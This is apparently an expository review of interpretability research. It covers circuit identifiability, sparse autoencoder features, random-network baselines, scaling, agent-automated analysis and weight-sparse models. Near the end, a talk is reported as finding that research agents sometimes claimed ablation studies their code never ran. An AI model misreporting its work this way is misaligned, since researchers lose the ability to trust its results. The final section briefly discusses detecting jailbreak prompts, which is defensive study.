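Hu and colleagues proposed in November 2026 that researchers treat their choice of unit as a hypothesis to test. They cite Morcos's and Bau's experiments, but neither set shows which unit is right for every network or task. A researcher who finds a selective neuron should check whether other neurons also carry the computation, and one who finds a pattern across a population should check whether a few neurons are enough to produce the behaviour.

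Experiments on animals show why removing a part in only one way may not be enough to judge its importance. Briefly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their song. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that receive the region's signals. Removing a part can therefore make it seem more important than it is, as well as hide its importance.

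Neurons in both halves of a mouse's brain are active while it prepares a movement. In one study, when researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to normal, but when they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Together, the results suggest that the two sides act as partly redundant modules that can restore each other, which neither intervention could have shown alone.

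Hu and colleagues also want researchers to check what stays the same as conditions change. They cite work in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent during training and across model sizes, even though the components that carried it out changed. In such a case, a description of the algorithm would still hold at the next checkpoint, but a list of what each head does might not.

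## Whether there is one right description

Two researchers can describe the same network differently without either being wrong, for example if one describes the algorithm and the other the attention heads that carry it out. But they can also have equally good evidence for explanations that can't both be true. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Someone who knows only that two numbers add up to 10 can't identify either number, and measuring the total more precisely doesn't help. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable only if no incompatible explanation passes the same tests. If several incompatible circuits pass, the tests don't show what the network does.

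*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. A network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, into two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. With B held at 0, the network still gives the right output on every input, so a circuit made of A alone is perfectly faithful. A circuit made of B alone is also perfectly faithful, as is one made of both. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the correct answer, which is the pair, and leaves A and B tied because they are interchangeable.

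Setting A or B directly can expose errors in these circuits that testing more inputs wouldn't. Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 makes the network output 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0, so it is wrong. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. In a large model, however, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

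### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough for the researchers to list and check every possible circuit. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler logic gates. One can check that at least one input is 1 (OR) and that they aren't both 1 (AND). Or one can check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and accept either. Both methods give the same answers, but their steps differ. When both inputs are 1, the OR and AND gates in the first method both give 1, while both checks in the second method give 0.

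Méloux and colleagues ran every possible sub-network on its own, and 85 of them got every answer right. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these 85 circuits as a logic gate. They found 45,543 consistent readings, an average of about 536 per circuit.

One neuron can have two readings. Suppose its activation is the sum of two binary inputs, so it is 0, 1, 1 or 2 on the four possible input pairs. The neuron computes OR if any activation above 0.5 counts as "on", and AND if the cutoff is 1.5. The reading also has to fit the neurons in the next layer, which rules out some choices but left hundreds in this network.

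Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that hold its intermediate values. They tested each match by swapping intermediate values between runs on different inputs. For example, when both inputs are 0, the OR-and-AND method outputs 1 if the result of its OR check is replaced with the result for the inputs 1 and 0. If certain neurons hold the OR result, copying their activations from the network's run on 1 and 0 into its run on 0 and 0 should make the network output 1 too. The share of swaps that give the predicted output is called interchange intervention accuracy. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 matches with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

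These totals overstate the disagreement because Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as conflicting when they place the same algorithm in different neurons. But the two algorithms do conflict, and the swapping test was supposed to detect that kind of difference.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search skipped the larger circuits. No network had exactly one reading. But networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations than those trained on one, at least up to four gates. A language model has to perform many tasks, so it may have less room for alternative explanations than a network that only computes XOR, but nobody can list all its circuits to check. Méloux and colleagues tested a somewhat larger network that distinguishes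 handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

### Features that split and merge

With sparse autoencoders, researchers also choose how many features the dictionary has. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a large enough dictionary would contain the model's true features. The paper defines a canonical set of features as one that is unique, complete, and made up of features that cannot be divided into smaller ones.

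Earlier work had shown that features can split. Trenton Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, it split into three features, one each for letters, digits and encoded text.

Features can also merge. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and shape, and describe a blue square as "blue" plus "square". A larger one might have nine, one for each combination. Both describe the activations equally well, but the penalty on active features is lower for the larger dictionary. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, using both at strength 1 gives a penalty of 2λ. Their sum has a length of about 1.41, so a single "blue square" feature gives a penalty of only about 1.41λ. The penalty therefore pushes the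 SAE towards merging the features even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

To look for merged features in a real model, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of an SAE for GPT-2 small. The second SAE split the "Einstein" feature into features for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of such parts picked the right original feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the original directions, so "Einstein" may also contain something that its parts don't capture.

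A small dictionary doesn't avoid the problem, because it leaves out features that a larger one has. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". On text where that feature was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger dictionary's was 0.29 higher. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size is right and advise researchers to try several and choose the one that suits the task. They studied only two models and did not test the largest dictionaries, but the reward for merging features doesn't disappear as a dictionary grows.

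### Plausible features in untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The copies had learned nothing, so any features in them must come from the text, the architecture or the SAE.

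A language model wrote a description of each sampled feature, then used it to judge whether the right words were marked in a set of passages. Descriptions of features from the random networks often scored about as well as those from the trained ones, especially in the larger models. When the researchers replaced every word given to a trained model with fresh random noise, the scores fell to about chance.

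The description of one feature from an untrained model mentioned people who train others. The feature's strongest examples included tennis coaches, sports shoes and medical training equipment, all called "trainers" in the texts. The network had no concept of training, but it turned the same token into a similar vector each time. Random layers preserve enough of this similarity for an SAE to find a feature for a single word, which is very easy to describe.

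A different measurement did distinguish the trained models from the random ones. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to four has 2 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, but not in the random ones. Some features in the trained models responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

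Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing beyond this in trained models. Their result shows that a high average score isn't evidence of learned computation unless a random network scores much lower. The same applies to descriptions of neurons. Tigges and colleagues compared neurons with random directions, which tests whether neurons are special within a trained model but not whether training produced what the descriptions pick out.

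### When the mapping does the work

Swapping tests are stricter than descriptions, because they check what happens when someone changes the network. But they depend on a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the mapping can be as complicated as one likes, almost any algorithm for a task matches almost any network that performs it. The proof makes these assumptions:

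- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

These assumptions are fairly mild for a language model. The second means that the activations always contain enough information to recover the whole input. A sufficiently complicated mapping can therefore recover the input, compute what the algorithm would do after a swap, and set the activations so that the network gives that answer. The network then passes the test even though the mapping carried out the algorithm.

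Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They used sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John, and an algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names come in the same order the second time. They trained flexible mappings on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Models with random weights scored 100% on the swapping test, although they couldn't do the task.

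The usual way to prevent this is to allow only linear mappings, which can rotate the activations but not bend them. For the largest of these models, the scores of linear mappings roughly followed the model's ability to do the task, and came close to perfect only once it was fully trained. The restriction assumes that the network stores each variable along straight directions in activation space, which may be true of many variables but not all. In the earlier table of cups and balls, the task depended on whether two neurons agreed, and no linear mapping could have found that variable. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear mapping can learn part of the task itself.

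Testing on new material can check a mapping without this assumption. The flexible mapping failed when the test used names that weren't in its training data. It had learned how to handle particular names, whereas a mapping that reflected how the network does the task should have worked for others too. A good score on unfamiliar names is therefore much stronger evidence than a perfect score on familiar ones.

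### Explanations as estimates

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many places in the scan without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 tests will produce about 50 false alarms.

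*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that an explanation of a network is also an estimate from limited data, and that researchers should report it like one. They should say which questions about the network the explanation has to answer, what kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measure a wrong answer. The error of an explanation is then

error = average over the questions of D(the network's answer, the explanation's answer)

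where D measures how far apart two answers are. A circuit's faithfulness fits this scheme. The possible explanations are circuits, and the question is what the model outputs when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Writing the choices down doesn't make them right, but a reader can then see if the researcher considered only two algorithms, for example.

The method should also face a null model, a network that is known to lack the mechanism in question. One makes B such networks, usually by randomising weights, and runs the whole analysis on each. Then

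p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 can be enough to get below the usual 5% threshold. The random networks need no training, so the test takes little compute.

The paper applies this test to probes on BERT. At every layer, probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing but were statistically indistinguishable from probes on 100 randomised versions of BERT. Words such as "excellent" reveal a lot about sentiment by themselves, and this information survives a pass through random layers. The probes' accuracy was therefore poor evidence that BERT had computed sentiment, though the test doesn't show that BERT lacks information about it. For parts of speech,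 only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the randomised networks.

In a third test, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. The null models kept the trained word vectors but had random weights in the later blocks. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random blocks reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained blocks raised it slightly. The trained model clearly beat the null models in its final layers, but training the blocks added much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

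Outperforming a random network is only a minimum requirement. In the example with neurons A and B, the circuit with only A would probably do far better than any circuit in a random network, but it would still be incomplete. The paper therefore also recommends measuring uncertainty. A researcher can repeat the circuit search on different samples of prompts and report how often each part appears. If one head appears in 95 of 100 circuits and another in 40, a single diagram containing both would hide that difference. If several explanations pass every test, the researcher should report all of them. The paper's recommendations don't apply to exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses rather than test them.

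### Neurons as fixed units

Researchers who prefer neurons can point out that neurons avoid part of this problem. An SAE's features depend on the dictionary size and the sparsity penalty, whereas the architecture fixes the neurons, so everyone who studies the same model works with the same list. If Cammarata is right that most neurons have a function we can describe, this is an advantage over learned features.

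But fixed units don't guarantee a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues built all their circuits from ordinary neurons and still found thousands of interpretations. The same neuron could be read as OR or AND, just as the same BERT neuron seemed to be about songs in one collection of text and dates in another.

The network may also store its variables somewhere other than in separate neurons. Sutter and colleagues tested this on a network that had to decide whether two pairs of vectors were alike, meaning that the vectors were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Mappings that could only assign whole neurons to variables generally scored worst. The network was tiny and the task artificial, so the result is weak evidence about neurons in language models. But it shows that choosing neurons, like choosing linear mappings, assumes something about where a network stores information.

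### Harmless differences and misleading ones

Another reply is that having several descriptions is not a problem. Hu and colleagues point out that accounts based on neurons, circuits and populations describe a network at different scales and don't exclude one another. This is true, but it doesn't answer Méloux and colleagues, who deliberately compared explanations of the same behaviour at the same level.

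Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a network's internal steps already contain an explanation of its behaviour, so there is still something definite to find. They distinguish explanations that only reproduce the model's outputs from those whose intermediate steps also match the model's. The second standard is better because it excludes circuits that reach the right answer through steps the model doesn't use. But the XOR explanations also had to match the network's internal states, and many did. Even if one explanation is the true one, researchers need evidence that distinguishes it from the others.

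Some researchers would settle for an explanation that lets them predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, which physicists can write in Lagrangian or Hamiltonian form. The two forms describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, so a physicist can use whichever is more convenient.

Differences between descriptions of a network are harmless when each description can be translated into the other. For example, the quantities a and b carry the same information as a + b and a − b, so a dictionary could use either pair. Hu and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained separately on the same model found different individual features but much the same subspaces. In that case it is safe to make claims about the subspace, but perhaps not about a single feature in it. Splitting a base64 feature into one for letters and one for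 digits is also harmless if the researcher only wants to know whether the model recognises base64. It becomes a problem if someone builds a monitor from the letter feature and expects it to detect digits too.

Differences between explanations mislead when the explanations predict different results for something that matters and nobody has checked which prediction is right. In the network with neurons A and B, for example, an engineer who had found only the circuit with A would delete A to remove the behaviour and expect the output to stay at 0. The behaviour would continue, because B is enough to produce it.

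## Whether explanation keeps pace with model size

In a network with two neurons, someone can set each neuron by hand to find out which explanation fails. Nobody can test every combination in a network with a million neurons, so a method that works on small models may not keep up as models grow. Larger models may use more parts at once, each explanation may take more work, or the explanations may cover a shrinking share of what the model does. A method can keep up in one of these respects but not the others. For example, AI agents might describe every neuron in a large model with little effort and still leave most of its behaviour unexplained.

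### More neurons for every token

The best evidence on the number of parts is inneratom-ai's November 2026 comparison of 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Six were mixtures of experts, and the other 17 were dense, meaning they run all their neurons on every token. inneratom-ai repeated Tigges and colleagues' test of removing weak activations to find how few neurons a model could keep on each token without its loss rising by more than the same 2.9%.

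In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed on each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other dense families:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in parameters | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
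| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 100× | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 23× | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 7× | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 4× | 1.4× |

In every family, the number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the number of parameters. It rose by roughly 20% to 60% each time the number of parameters doubled.

How much this matters depends on what a researcher wants to explain. The figures imply that the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, and researchers only have to describe each one once. Tracing everything that goes into one token is much harder, since 286,000 neurons contribute to it. Explaining a single choice takes far fewer neurons, because comparing two similar prompts leaves out whatever they have in common. Arora and colleagues needed about 200 for subject-verb agreement.

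inneratom-ai also re-examined the mixture-of-experts model from the Goodfire study. The 7.8% of neurons that Tigges and colleagues kept did not include those in the shared expert. With the shared expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, 12% were enough to stay within the 2.9% limit. The original figure therefore made the model look sparser than it is, but the correction still leaves most of the active neurons dispensable on any given token.

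In mixtures of experts, the routing step sends similar tokens to the same expert, so each neuron there processes a narrow range of text. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on the Goodfire model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, so the result may not apply there.

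A 2.9% rise in loss also doesn't do the same damage to every model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, points out that a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because further improvement takes more compute as the loss falls. Suppose the loss can never go below 1.7, and the part above 1.7 halves with each hundredfold increase in training compute. If a small model has a loss of 2.7, a 2.9% rise makes it only as good as a model trained with about 61% of the compute. If a larger model has a loss of 2.0, the same percentage rise makes it only as good as one trained with about 31%. These numbers are made up, but they suggest that the test allowed more damage to large models. If the limit were instead the same percentage reduction in equivalent training compute for every model, the number of neurons needed would probably rise even faster.

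The study counts the neurons that matter but doesn't cover what they mean. A large model could need 20 times as many neurons as a small one, and those neurons could be just as easy to interpret. inneratom-ai plans a separate study to test Cammarata's claim that about 90% of poles have one main job.

### One behaviour in a 70-billion-parameter model

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, by Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), was the first serious test of whether circuit analysis works at scale. It examined how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, which requires identifying the correct answer and giving its letter. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. When the models had to give the letter, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about as well as guessing, while the 70-billion-parameter version scored 68%.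 The researchers studied only how the model finds the letter, not how it identifies the correct answer.

They began with each component's direct contribution to the output. The logits are a sum of contributions from every attention head and MLP layer, apart from the final rescaling, so a single run of the model gives all of them at once. For a question whose answer is A, the researchers calculated

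net contribution = (contribution to the logit of A) − (average contribution to the logits of A, B, C and D)

A head that adds 2 to A and nothing to the other letters has a net contribution of 2 − 0.5, or 1.5. A head that adds 2 to all four scores zero, because it doesn't help the model choose between them.

Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers. Only 45 of these components, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers, supplied 80% of the positive contributions. The researchers copied in the activations of all 45 from a run on a question with a different correct letter. This recovered almost all of the model's performance on the new letter, so the techniques for finding important parts also worked well on a much larger model.

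Working out what the parts represent was harder. Some heads attend to the correct letter and copy it to the output. Lieberum and colleagues found that three dimensions were enough to describe how such a head selects the letter on ordinary questions, and that these dimensions partly encode a position in a list, such as "third item". But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this explanation accounted for only part of the head's behaviour. They also couldn't fully explain why the two components with the largest direct contributions had much less effect when patched.

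Hendrycks and Hiscott counted this partial circuit as a failure, but it is better evidence for a narrower conclusion, that finding the parts became easier to scale before understanding them did. The 45 components are also only the end of the circuit, and the researchers treated each MLP layer as a single unit, although it contains many neurons.

### Handing the work to agents

Much of the work of understanding a network's parts is repetitive, so it suits AI agents. If a person takes ten minutes to describe a neuron, describing the 1.3 million neurons of the largest Gemma 3 model would take one person about 110 working years. An automated system could describe them all for about $130,000, assuming a price of ten cents a description. The real price depends on how many experiments the agent runs on each neuron, but human labour no longer has to limit the description of single neurons.

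Early attempts to automate explanation suggested that its quality would not keep pace with model size. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* summarises the 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started, in which one language model described neurons and another used the descriptions to simulate their activations. Scores improved slowly as the model writing the descriptions got larger, but fell sharply as the model under study got larger. If that trend had continued, improving the describing model might never have made up for the growth of the model under study.

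The newer results from Cammarata and from Tigges and colleagues look much better, but they come from different models and tools. A fair test of the trend would apply the same procedure to small and large models from the same family.

Agents improve on the earlier method mainly because they can experiment. An agent can look at texts that activate a neuron, guess what they have in common, write new texts that should or shouldn't activate it, and revise the guess when a prediction fails. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), an agent proposes several competing explanations and designs prompts to test them. This should help with neurons such as the one for cats and cars, whose activating texts can fit more than one explanation.

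Their system also searches for features that nobody has listed. An agent writes sets of prompts, and the system links each resulting activation to its nearest neighbours. It then looks for candidate features that statistically separate groups of prompts and whose examples make sense together. The second requirement makes the results easier to read, though it could make the system miss features that a model uses but people have no word for.

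Research involves more than describing individual neurons. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* reports that agents for running experiments differ from those for writing software, and still fall short in places after several months of use. One likely reason is that an experiment can run without an error and still support the wrong conclusion, while a faulty program usually fails visibly.

Checking automated interpretability research is now a problem of its own. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on the site of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes MechEvalAgent, a system that checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether its experiments give the same results when rerun, and whether its findings extend to new cases. The talk reports that agents sometimes claimed to have done ablation studies when their code showed they hadn't. It argues that automation won't advance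 interpretability unless the checking is at least partly automated too, but that researchers don't yet have the tools to evaluate the agents that do the checking.

Rerunning the code would show that a reported ablation was never run, but it would not reveal a poor choice in the analysis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a neuroscience study in which different research groups got different results from the same data on the same question. Agents built on the same model might agree because they share blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups.

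Small error rates also add up. If 5% of descriptions are wrong, a circuit of 200 neurons will contain ten wrong ones on average. Ten errors among minor neurons might do no harm, but one at the step that links Dallas to Texas could change the whole explanation.

### How much of a model researchers can explain

Researchers report coverage in ways that are hard to compare. Lindsey and colleagues said their attribution graphs provided satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves. The figure is a share of prompts rather than of the model's computation, much of which can be missing even from a graph that gives insight. Because it comes from one model, it also can't show whether coverage falls with size.

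Another approach is to replace part of a model with its explanation and measure how much performance remains. Bushnaq estimated in 2024 that inserting one leading SAE at a single layer usually reduced a language model's performance to about that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even less than a hundredth, of the original compute. Studying circuits would require SAEs at several layers, which could lower performance further. Nanda replied that converting the loss into compute is difficult because the right scaling curve is hard to find. The estimate is two years old, and later methods may do better.

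Jacob Hilton's estimate is much lower. According to *Media Monitor*, he wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that Cammarata's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. The article doesn't explain how he arrived at the number, so it is best read as a judgement about how much remains to be understood. An earlier essay of his shows that he sets a demanding standard for understanding.

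*AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of tiny models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest one that Hilton and his colleagues at the Alignment Research Center more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They have put substantial effort into one with 432 and still don't fully understand it.

That model takes a sequence of ten numbers and outputs the position of the second-largest. Given 3, 9, 5 and 7, a four-number version should output "fourth". The model is a recurrent network, which processes the numbers one at a time and updates the same 16 neurons after each. It has 432 parameters: 16 weights from the input to the neurons, 16 × 16 between the neurons, and 10 × 16 from the neurons to the possible answers.

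Hilton defines an explanation of such a model as a mechanistic estimate of how well it performs, meaning one that comes from reasoning about the model's structure rather than from trying examples. For instance, if the model must choose among ten positions, one could estimate its accuracy at 10% from the number of positions alone, though this mechanistic estimate would be very poor.

One way to score an explanation is to compare it with ordinary sampling. If a model is right 95% of the time, running it on 10,000 random sequences will typically give an estimate within about 0.2 percentage points of the true accuracy. An explanation should do at least as well with the same amount of computation. Hilton says achieving this for most of the larger models in the collection, including the one with 432 parameters, would be a major research breakthrough. Success would help with rare failures, because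 a million random samples would probably miss a failure that happens once in a billion cases.

Full understanding requires more, and Hilton measures it by counting, in bits, how much about the model's performance remains surprising. A result with a probability of 1 in 1,024 carries 10 bits of surprise. If a model answers 20 yes-or-no questions correctly and nobody knows why, its performance carries 20 bits of surprise, since guessing would succeed about once in a million tries. An explanation can reduce the surprise, but any unlikely coincidence it relies on adds to the total. For full understanding, the total should be no greater than the selection that went into the model, also measured in bits. Choosing the best of 1,024 random models, for example, takes 10 bits of selection, so a full explanation could leave at most 10 bits of surprise.

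This standard explains why Hilton and Cammarata disagree so strongly about similar evidence. Cammarata calls his retrained image classifier the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands, because he can read its neurons and follow how they combine. To meet Hilton's standard, he would also have to derive the classifier's accuracy from that understanding, which he might not be able to do even if he knew what every neuron was for.

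If Hilton's 0.01% referred to parameters, it would mean 100 million of them in a trillion-parameter model. That is about three million times as many as in the largest model he considers fully understood, so by his strictest standard the share understood would be far below 0.01%. But most purposes may not require that standard. An engineer who wants to know whether a model is using a particular fact doesn't need to derive the model's accuracy on everything else.

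Hilton thinks the field has put too much effort into partly understanding very complicated models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones. Google DeepMind's interpretability team took a different approach, announcing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards directly solving problems that matter for safety.

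Outsiders also can't test the newest commercial models. testingthewaters notes that nobody outside the companies knows whether Goodfire's techniques work on models whose designs are secret. The techniques could explain more or less of those models than the evidence from open ones suggests.

### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

Some of the difficulty may be mathematical. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, studied plain multilayer networks that give a yes-or-no answer. They asked how hard it is to answer two questions:

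- Is there a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the full network on one particular input?
- Is there a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output on every possible input?

Both problems have been proved NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can solve every case in a number of steps that is at most proportional to a fixed power of the network's size. The obvious method, testing every set of neurons, takes about a billion tests for 30 neurons and about a billion billion for 60.

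The proof turns a known hard problem into a circuit search. The known problem is to decide whether a group of people contains k who all know one another. Adolfi and colleagues show how to build a network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. They set the weights so that the network has a sufficient circuit of size

k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2

exactly when the group contains k people who all know one another. For k = 3, the circuit has 3 neurons for the pairs, 3 for the people and 2 others, or 8 in total. A fast way to find the smallest circuit in any network would therefore also be a fast way to find such groups.

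Looking only for small circuits doesn't remove the problem. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 neurons from 1,000. Adolfi and colleagues proved, under another widely accepted assumption, that no method avoids this kind of growth in general, even with limits on the size of the circuit and the weights. They also proved that finding approximate answers is infeasible in general. Because these results hold for any method, they apply to AI agents as much as to people.

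But these results describe the worst case. The proof uses networks designed to encode puzzles about groups of people, and a network trained on text may have structure that makes its circuits easier to find. Software often solves large scheduling and routing problems, even though such problems are NP-hard in general. The proof doesn't establish how hard it is to find circuits in a typical trained network, so only experiments on trained networks can settle that.

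Researchers can also settle for a circuit that may not be the smallest. For a single input, they can remove neurons one at a time, keeping each removal that leaves the output unchanged, until removing any one of the remaining neurons would change the output. With 1,000 neurons, this takes at most about half a million runs of the network. ACDC does something similar with connections.

As with ACDC, the answer this shortcut gives can depend on the order of the search. The smallest circuit may be an unnecessarily hard target, but the easier target brings back the problem of several equally good explanations.

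### Training models to be readable

An alternative is to train networks whose circuits are small from the start. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept from all the weights to about 1 in 1,000 in their sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

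The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which means it typically gave the right answer a probability of about 86%. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

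The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections, where a node is a neuron or one of the channels that carry information between parts of the model. An early MLP layer produces one signal that marks any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second, which determines the closing mark. A person can check every step. The main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a person can also examine the ones the circuit doesn't use.

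A circuit for closing lists led to a more impressive test. The circuit has to tell a simple list from a list inside another list, which needs two closing brackets. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's value over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. With a cutoff of 0.15, for example, two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly detects nesting. But if a longer inner list brings the total to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, and the model should mistake the nested list for a simple one.

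As the explanation predicted, the model failed on longer lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the test examples hadn't shown that failure. The explanation also meets the standard testingthewaters proposed, that an explanation should tell people more about the model's behaviour than they could learn from the prompt alone.

The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. At that rate, a thousand behaviours would take one person about four working years. Agents might do it faster, but someone would still have to decide which behaviours to study.

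The larger obstacle is that making the models more interpretable can make them less capable. For a fixed total number of weights, deleting more of them made the models easier to interpret but worse at predicting code. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both interpretability and prediction. But the researchers found it hard to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe such models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and consider them unlikely ever to match the leading models.

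*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up, reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. It also counts the zeros as trivially interpretable and concludes that a large fraction of all the weights can be explained. The result for nonzero weights is more informative, because if only 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, 99.9% of all weights would count as interpretable even if nobody understood any of the nonzero ones.

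Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain existing models. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a learned translation between their activations at every layer, so that either model could take over from the other partway through a computation. A researcher could find a circuit in the sparse model and use the translation to test it in the ordinary one. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* presents these results as preliminary. Like a transcoder, the sparse model is a substitute and may work differently from the original.

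## Whether looking inside beats simpler methods

Training a sparse model to explain an existing one takes a lot of compute, as does training a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder. To justify that compute, the resulting explanation should help someone predict, detect or change the original model's behaviour better than methods that need less compute, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, counting words or fitting a probe to labelled examples.

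A simpler method may match an impressive result from looking inside a model. For example, if an SAE feature identifies harmful requests with 90% accuracy but a list of 50 suspicious words does equally well, the result gives no reason to train an SAE. Such comparisons don't prove whether an account of the model is correct. A correct account may offer no advantage because the task is too easy to need it, and steering can outperform a simpler method by changing behaviour along a direction that the model never normally uses.

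### Sparse autoencoders against probes

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They cared most about prompts unlike the training examples, such as jailbreaks, which are written to trick a model into ignoring its rules. SAEs seemed to have an advantage there. If a feature represents harmful intent itself, a classifier built from a few such features should ignore coincidental patterns in the training data. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in the activation vector, so it might rely on those patterns.

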